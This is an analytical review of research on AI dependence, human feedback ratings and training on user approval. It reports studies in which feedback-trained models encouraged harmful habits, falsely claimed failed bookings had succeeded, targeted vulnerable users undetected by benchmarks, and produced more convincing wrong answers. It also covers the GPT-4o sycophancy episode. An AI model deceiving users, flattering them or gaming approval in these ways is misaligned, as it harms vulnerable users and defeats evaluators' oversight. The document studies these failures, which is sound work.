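All of this is self-reported. Someone who checks an answer quickly but competently may not remember thinking critically about it, and someone who spends ten minutes worrying about an answer may still miss the error. People may also have good reason to check less where the AI is reliable. The survey can't show whether anyone's habits had changed, because all the participants used AI weekly and answered only once.

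The survey in *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) is weaker evidence, though it is often cited. Gerlich recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media and asked them 23 questions about their background, AI use, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. Those who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores, which Gerlich attributes partly to offloading.

The size of this relationship is unclear because the paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as -0.49 in one table and -0.68 in another. A third table, supposedly about critical thinking at different levels of AI use, lists education, gender, occupation and age but not AI use. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a different table, which had been printed as a copy of the third, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected.

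Nearly half of the participants had doctorates, so they were far from typical of the population. *Highly-Cited "AI Erodes Critical Thinking" Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a page from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarizes further objections by the blogger Pookins. He argues that the survey measured what people believed about their thinking rather than how well they thought, and that several questions meant to measure different things were nearly the same. If so, a strong correlation between AI use and offloading may mostly reflect people giving similar answers to similar questions. These objections don't depend on whether the study was AI generated.

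Even a sound survey of this type could not show which factor causes the other. People who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more often, and the heaviest users in Gerlich's data were also the youngest.

### What frequent users do better

Frequent users of AI are clearly better than other people at judging whether a person or an AI wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested people on this with nonfiction articles. Half of the articles came from newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half using the same titles.

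Five readers who often used language models for writing and editing recognized 93% of the AI-written articles among the first 60 and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. Four readers who used language models rarely, never, or only for other purposes were close to guessing, recognizing 57% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagging about half of the human-written ones. The frequent users had received no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles over five rounds.

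The study had only nine readers. The frequent users worked with text a lot, so they may have been closer readers before they used AI. The articles required no specialist knowledge, and the readers did not have to judge whether the claims in them were true.

Skill at recognizing AI-written articles did not always transfer to new models. One frequent user who had never worked with Anthropic's Claude recognized 80% of its articles but also mistook 30% of the human-written ones in that round for AI. Another, who had done well on earlier models, recognized only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the model had instructions to sound more human. This user had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author.

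But the group still got nearly everything right, because its five members made mistakes on different articles. It is mildly reassuring that long experience with similar tools had not led them to make the same mistakes, so the group was still equivalent to well over one independent judge.

### Why people can gain one skill and lose another

People who use an assistant learn to recognize its writing because they always know which text it wrote. Someone who reads thousands of ChatGPT's replies will learn the words it uses most often and the way it ends an essay. But the errors in those replies are not labeled, and experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback don't learn to distrust a model even when it is always wrong.

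The fluency of AI answers may make errors even harder to learn from. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), quick, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, especially if they are new to a subject. Users also stop doing the tasks that would have kept their own knowledge fresh.

A frequent user can therefore become better at judging how an answer is written but worse at judging whether it is right. The table shows how much each kind of knowledge probably matters in different rating tasks. It is inferred from the studies above, none of which compared raters on all these tasks.

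| Rating task | Familiarity with AI writing | Subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better-written of two emails | Matters most, since the rater notices stock phrases and padding | Matters little |
| Checking an answer about medicine or tax | Helps the rater to distrust a confident tone | Matters most, unless the rater can look up the answer |
| Reviewing code that no automatic test covers | Helps with common mistakes | Matters most, particularly skill in debugging |
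| Judging personal advice | Helps the rater to notice flattery | Experience of making such decisions matters about as much |
| Judging an assistant's report on work the rater didn't see | Helps the rater to suspect that a failure is missing | Needed to know what evidence of success to ask for |

In some tasks, learning to discount polish could improve frequent users' feedback even if they also miss more errors. In the earlier example, raters who missed the error chose the correct answer 30% of the time. Suppose frequent users who miss it choose the correct answer 45% of the time. If their error detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the correct answer wins 75% of comparisons instead of 82%, and the data get worse. If it falls from 40% to 30%, the correct answer wins 60% instead of 56%, and the data get better. When raters miss most errors anyway, their reaction to style affects the result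 more than the few errors they catch.

These numbers are made up, and the example assumes that people who recognize an AI's style discount it, but they may like it. Russell and colleagues asked their readers to judge who had written each article, not which one they preferred. In preference data, both answers usually come from AI, so recognizing AI writing helps only if one answer shows more of its faults than the other.

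### Whether people know how well they judge

Raters who are losing subject knowledge do less damage if they realize it, because they can look things up or decline to judge. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024, later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested how well people assess work they have done with AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants solved about 13, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their score by about four.

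People who knew more about AI were more confident and assessed themselves less accurately. A second experiment with 452 people produced the same pattern of results. It paid participants for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI.

The questionnaire measured AI literacy, which covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use, so the result doesn't show that experienced users misjudge themselves more, although it is often read that way. Someone who has taken a machine learning course and used ChatGPT for a week can score higher than someone who has depended on it for years. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have described themselves as more knowledgeable.

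*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, found no such overestimation. Participants predicted their scores on a final six-item test, and on average their predictions were too low. Those who had used AI without added safeguards underestimated by 0.5 items and those who had not used it by 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' confidence in individual answers also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Overestimation may therefore depend on the task, or on whether people are judging work they have just finished or predicting how they will do.

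In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the people with the least experience misjudged their own accuracy most. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 but did little better than chance. The frequent users rated theirs at 4.4 and were nearly always right. Their average confidence fell to 4.2 when they moved on to the unfamiliar o1-pro, so they had noticed that the task was harder. One of them missed 25 of the 30 o1-pro articles and had no way of knowing it, because nobody told the readers which answers were wrong.

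## What records from deployed assistants show

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of real conversations, some with voluntary user ratings. These records cover far more people than the experiments do, including people who depend on an assistant in daily life. But the users chose how they used the assistant, and most never rate anything.

In the largest study of such records, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's judgment and compared those conversations' ratings with the average.

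### Conversations that might distort judgment

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential distortion. The table gives Anthropic's figures for how often severe cases occurred.

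| Potential distortion of | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives and officials are conspiring against them | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | A user keeps asking Claude who is right in a relationship and accepts its verdicts | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a user's messages to a romantic partner, and the user appears to send them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

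Distortion could have occurred in all of these conversations, but it may not have. A user who sends Claude's message unchanged may be entirely happy with it, and what the user really values is rarely clear from a transcript.

Opus also rated each conversation for dependence. "Moderate" meant the user had difficulty functioning without AI, and "severe" meant they could not function without it. Severe dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, and moderate or severe dependence in about 1 in 390. In one group of severe cases, users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. The more dependent a user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have the potential for distortion.

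The classifications are rough. When one person labeled 50 conversations by hand, Opus gave the same severity level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement was higher than average on dependence and lower on distorted actions.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of positive ratings.

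The researchers then looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when their actions or value judgments appeared distorted. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

One explanation is that users give an answer a lower rating only when they notice the harm. Someone who sends a bad message sees how the other person reacts, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to think Claude misled them. A model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid advice that quickly goes wrong, but not convincing falsehoods.

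However, the method produces part of this contrast. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while the signs of a distorted action included expressions of regret. People who write such remarks will tend to press thumbs-up, and people who express regret will tend to press thumbs-down. The result for value judgments is the weakest, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that classifier on, and it found no cases among the 1.5 million conversations.

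The higher approval for potential distortion has a similar weakness. The instructions for Opus treated a user's objections as a reason to lower the severity rating. Users who object to an answer are presumably less likely to approve of it, so leaving many of them out of the flagged group would raise its approval rate even if the answers were no more popular. Opus also classified the whole conversation up to the rated message, so a user may have approved of something other than the part that raised concern.

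### The comparison that is missing

The most direct test of whether dependence inflates ratings would be to compare approval at each level of dependence. Sharma and colleagues don't report this comparison in the main text or the appendices, although they had the necessary data. They also classified the rated conversations for dependence, and an appendix shows how often dependence appeared each month.

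The sample was probably large enough to make a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates easy to see. If moderate or severe dependence was as common among rated conversations as in the general sample, about 1,450 rated conversations would show it, enough to estimate their approval rate to within about 2 percentage points.

In the study, dependence was associated with potential distortion, and potential distortion was associated with approval. This doesn't establish that dependence is associated with approval, because the dependent users could be the least satisfied people in the flagged group, like the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who came to want their AI more while liking it less.

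### Good help, different topics or later dates

Approval may be high because the help was good. Someone who has put off writing to their landlord for weeks and gets a clear, polite letter from Claude has good reason to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues accept that high approval could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others that users might endorse on reflection.

Researchers can check whether users' approval is deserved by asking other people to judge the same replies. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on an early public chatbot from Meta, did this on a small scale. Paid raters agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Users may have known better than the raters what they needed, so the other 30% of likes weren't necessarily inflated. But if raters agreed less often with likes from dependent users than with likes from other users, that would be evidence of inflation.

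Another possibility is that people rate responses to some kinds of request more generously than others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) divides messages into "asking", which covers advice, explanations and help with decisions, and "doing", which covers tasks such as drafting an email. Asking gets better ratings, including in direct feedback from users, according to a passage quoted in National Review. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports the same pattern. Conversations in which people hand over personal decisions often involve asking, so they might get high ratings for that reason alone.

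Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for flagged conversations in every subject area, so the mix of subjects probably doesn't explain it. The type of request still might, because in every subject people both ask for advice and have the assistant do the work. A programmer, for example, can ask Claude whether a design is sound or have it write the code.

The date of the conversation could matter too. Monthly approval of Claude rose from a low of 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the share of flagged conversations also rose, especially from about June 2025. Flagged conversations were therefore more concentrated in months when users approved of nearly everything more often, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. Such an imbalance can look like a preference for flagged conversations, as in the earlier example of generous and strict users.

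The effect of dates is probably small. Suppose 2% of conversations were flagged up to May 2025 and 5% from June onward. Dates alone would then put the approval rate of flagged conversations about 1 point above average. Even if every flagged conversation came from the month with the highest approval, the difference would be only about 4 points.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure preference without ratings, by checking whether a subject became more popular in months when more of its conversations were flagged. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and -0.92 for software development. But each correlation is based on about 14 months of data, and any two quantities that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated. Mental health conversations became more common and software conversations less common, while flagged conversations became more common overall, so the correlations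 are weak evidence of what users prefer.

### Who leaves ratings

High approval could also arise because users choose whether to rate, and very few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of 372 developers using the coding assistant Cider Chat, found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations.

Accounts differ on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people respond mostly when something has gone wrong. They cite an assistant whose ratings were only 34% positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were good. Dissatisfied users must therefore have been more than nine times as likely to leave a rating. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains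 that satisfied users may simply leave the conversation.

About 80% of Claude's thumbs ratings are positive, and Anthropic thinks they overrepresent both very good and very bad experiences. It's hard to say how many users were satisfied without knowing how willing satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate. The table shows three possibilities that would each produce 80% positive ratings.

| Willingness to rate | Share of all users who are satisfied |
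|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users are nine and a half times as likely to rate | 97% |
| Both groups are equally likely to rate | 80% |
| Satisfied users are twice as likely to rate | 67% |

Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways to correct for selection. They took a public dataset with known quality scores and simulated users who rated bad answers more often than good ones. The plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points too low. A statistical model given rough estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond was off by 4 to 13 points. The models they tried without those estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because different combinations of satisfaction and willingness to rate fit the same data equally well.

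Selection in who leaves a rating can explain the higher approval of flagged conversations only if it differs from selection in ordinary ones. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied in both kinds of conversation. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, approval there is 70%. Flagged conversations are often long and personal, so satisfied users may feel grateful and be twice as likely to rate them as dissatisfied users are. Approval would then be 82%, even though users were no happier and nobody exaggerated their satisfaction.

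Conversation length may have a similar effect. Opus usually gave a high severity rating only when a pattern continued over many messages, and some of the severe cases lasted more than a hundred messages. People who dislike being told what to do will often leave before such a pattern develops, so those who remain are the ones who like it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The last explanation is that users rated some answers higher than they deserved. The best evidence for this in Claude's records is the approval from people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, since an answer that confirms an imaginary conspiracy is bad even if the user likes it. Even in these cases, the study shows that users approved of bad answers, but not that dependence caused this.

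Each explanation predicts a different result from data that a developer could collect.

| Reason for high approval | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The help was good | Independent experts approve of the same replies about as often as the users did |
| Topics or dates differ | The gap disappears when researchers compare similar requests to the same model in the same month |
| Satisfied users stay longer or rate more often | The gap disappears when the developer picks users at random early in a conversation and nearly all of them give a rating |
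| Users overrate the answers | Experts approve less often than the users did, and some users lower their ratings once they see the consequences |

Several of these could be true at once. Later ratings would also miss people who never discover that a belief is false, so the comparison with experts is more informative for factual questions. Later ratings may be better for personal advice, where experts may not know what the user values.

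To test the effect of dependence, a developer would have to make these comparisons separately for dependent users and others. A single conversation isn't enough to identify dependent users, because a person can depend on Claude without mentioning it. Anthropic also can't follow one person's ratings over time, because it detaches ratings from user IDs.

### A reward model's response

Users' approval affects a model only if it influences training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model gave higher scores to replies that supported distortion, for example by confirming a delusion or making a personal decision for the user. The reward model was the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

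Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a message likely to invite a reply that supported distortion. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such a reply from a model told to be as validating and directive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which supported distortion.

The researchers had the reward model choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting replies among its choices did not change substantially as the sets grew. It should have risen if the model favored distortion and fallen if the model discouraged it.

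This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, since the reward model did not show the strong preference that users' ratings might have suggested. Other training data may have offset the users' approval, or the approval may have reflected who chose to rate more than what people prefer. But the researchers didn't train a reward model on the thumbs ratings, so their test can't show what would happen if a developer used those ratings directly, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update in April 2025. A neutral reward model also wouldn't correct an assistant that already gives such replies.

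The reward model sometimes scored a distorting reply higher than the alternative, which the average does not show. In one example, a user who is tired, hungry and behind with a report asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows their situation best and asks what seems doable. The first scored 0.84 and the second -0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply that raters would prefer the first reply about 73% of the time.

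Many people would agree with that choice, because the user had asked for a decision and the stakes were low. The example shows that the category of distorting replies is broad. Sharma and colleagues note that Opus sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". At other times it classified replies differently for no apparent reason. Random errors of this kind would make a real preference harder to detect.

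### How often users question an answer

Conversation records also contain some evidence of how carefully people check answers. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. A model checked each conversation for 11 behaviors that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly or questioning Claude's reasoning.

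In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program. Users gave more direction in these conversations but checked less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

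The work's polish may have made checking seem unnecessary, as the assertive tone did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of a web page, and that users may have checked the work elsewhere, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague.

A thumbs-up is good evidence that a program works if users test it before they rate it, but mostly reflects how the program looks if they rate it as soon as it appears. The study did not include ratings, so it can't show which is more common.

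Users who refined an answer over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context, as those who accepted the first answer. This doesn't mean that asking people to refine answers would make them more critical. Questioning an answer requires another message, which may itself count as refinement. Users also have more opportunities to show any of the measured behaviors in a longer conversation.

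About 86% of the conversations involved refinement, so users usually didn't just accept the first answer. However, the sample left out the shortest conversations, where people may be most likely to accept it. The figures also describe conversations rather than people, and the same person might question Claude closely about a contract but accept its first suggestion for dinner.

### What experienced users do

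The study did not compare new users with experienced ones, but Anthropic has for Claude Code, a tool that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many of its actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. They can also interrupt it while it works.

Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do, and they also more often let it run without approvals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reposted by the Greek Courier, found that people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that share grew with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

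Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. If so, experience does not simply make people passive. But the increase in interruptions is small, as The Decoder points out, and some of the increase in automatic approval may be only because people had learned to change the settings.

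The interruption rates are also per turn, and turns differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude took about 5 actions after each message from a novice and 12 after each message from an expert. If turns lengthen by the same amount as people gain experience with the tool, a new user interrupts about once per 100 actions and an experienced one about once per 133. Experienced users would then be watching each action slightly less closely. The comparison is rough because the second study measured knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool.

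That study suggests that delegating a lot of work isn't a sign of weak judgment, since experts delegated more per message and also did better. The strictest standard of success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Sessions with novices met it 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison is slightly circular, because a model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session where Claude has to correct the user may be going badly anyway.

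Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices ended in failure without any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. If people who give up seldom press thumbs-down, a coding tool's ratings will come mostly from users who knew enough to benefit from it.

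## What happens when models are trained on approval

Researchers have used simulated users and paid evaluators to test what models learn from people's approval, and a few companies have described what happened when they trained on real customers' reactions.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closest to studying the whole path from a dependent user to a changed model, although their users were simulated. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to messages from many simulated users, and a second language model rated the replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth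 as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings where a responsible answer could cost the model approval.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
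| Booking | A user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan "clever" and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

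In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. One group was "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist" and approved when the chatbot encouraged their habit. The other group was independent and approved of sound advice. The chatbot could read each user's character traits in a memory section before it replied.

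Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else normal advice. In the earlier worked example about missed errors, dependent raters had to supply more than 82% of the judgments before training rewarded the wrong answer. Everyone in that example shared one pair of answers, so careful raters' judgments also protected the careless raters. A chatbot that can tell users apart can treat them differently, so approval from the other 98% doesn't discourage it from misleading the 2%.

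The researchers designed the simulated dependent users to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows only what would follow if real dependent users did the same. The model didn't need a description of these users as dependent to target them. In a variant where half the users were vulnerable, the only visible difference between the groups was their favorite color, red or blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable group faster than before. A chatbot could therefore learn to treat dependent users differently without any record of their dependence, as long as something it can see correlates with their ratings.

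In another variant, both groups of users began with identical information, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

This kind of targeting is mainly a risk with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. Raters who chat with the model are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves in the conversation.

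The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. But all these models are small by current standards, and simulated approval was their main or only reward. Developers of commercial assistants combine many signals, which may be why the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favor distorting replies. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often such targeting would occur in a product.

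### Tests and filters that missed the problem

The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. When only 2% of users in training were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. This makes sense, because the test questions didn't come from users with the traits that triggered the harmful behavior.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

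The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behavior by mixing public safety data into every round of training, but this had little effect, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful before they could be used as approved examples. The researchers tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

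In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter had trouble detecting this as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. If users keep rewarding a behavior, removing its most obvious examples can push a model toward subtler forms of it.

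### Real people and more convincing errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training changes how well real people catch a model's errors. In one task, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then had people judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which.

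The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task | Source of reward in training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
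| Reading | Reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The main results are the increases of 24.1 percentage points for reading with the specialized reward model and 18.3 points for programming. People's overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models had barely improved at either task.

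The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch, and not because the evaluators had become careless. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On reading questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to follow, so evaluators depended more on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

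The error detection rate can therefore fall without any change in the raters, which matters for the claim about missed errors. If every wrong answer that people did not approve counts as a detected error, the rate for reading questions dropped from 59% to 35%. In the earlier example of a correct answer competing with a more polished wrong one, that drop would reduce the correct answer's share of wins from 68% to 53%. The study did not measure whether the evaluators relied on AI, and the explanation does not assume that they did.

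### Did ordinary training cause this?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the study's setup caused much of the effect. Carroll was also one of the two lead researchers on the simulated-user experiment, and the critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the study shows this happening under standard training.

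The critics examined the code and found that the reading model received only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. Since the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly this way, it's not surprising that it learned to sound convincing. When the critics repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

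A follow-up experiment repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training on a reward model's approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

The critics also tested their improved setup after again cutting the story short for the assistant and hiding it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model's accuracy fell as its reward rose. The older model or the lack of reasoning probably contributed. This is hard to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' own statement that the missing information was entirely responsible.

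The programming result is less affected. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but the critics did not retrain that model or repeat any of the work with human evaluators. The finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

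Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The published paper does not mention this, but the argument is somewhat persuasive here. A rater who approves a summary without opening the source is much like a reward model that was not given the story. If dependence makes people less willing or able to check sources, the flawed experiment may represent their ratings better than the corrected one.

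A separate experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar tradeoff. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace test set, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real customers is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the model's memory, and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, the company concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in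 check, and that user feedback had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

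OpenAI had used users' approval both as a reward in training the model and as a reason to release it. Comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with the user test would not have exposed a bias that affected both. Even so, OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognized the problem, so the feedback may have helped reveal the sycophancy as well as cause it.

The case is good evidence that a reward based on ordinary users' approval can contribute to sycophancy in a major product. It's less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since OpenAI did not report retraining the model without them. The case also provides no evidence about dependent users in particular, because OpenAI reported the reactions of its test users as a whole. People who had never relied on ChatGPT for anything important might have enjoyed the flattery just as much.

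OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good.

### Hearts, goodbyes and return visits

Meta had meanwhile published a more controlled test of training on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji. They added its scores to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million user messages each.

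| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

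However, the goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If goodbyes caused that difference, raising their share of messages from 0.7% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. A cheerful tone can be harmless, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could not have limited errors in cheerful answers.

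Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. A small number of reactions changed the tone for everyone who used that version, including people who never sent a heart.

The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most attached to a chatbot. But Han and colleagues did not measure attachment, and people already sent the most hearts in these uses. Safety scores fell in both trained versions. Users rarely reward refusals, even justified ones, and the researchers' attempt to filter out data that penalized justified refusals made only a marginal difference.

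Meta's engineers were more cautious in *CharacterFlywheel*, the project on social chatbots. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, and seven of the eight models they released to the public increased how much people used the chatbots. The twelfth version failed. A reward model trained on conversations with users scored its replies higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 44% of the time, and people used the chatbot slightly less. The engineers took this as a sign that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now try to keep such preference rates below 65% and don't use predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward, partly because users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often give one to the final answer. Training on these ratings would teach a model to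 stop asking clarifying questions.

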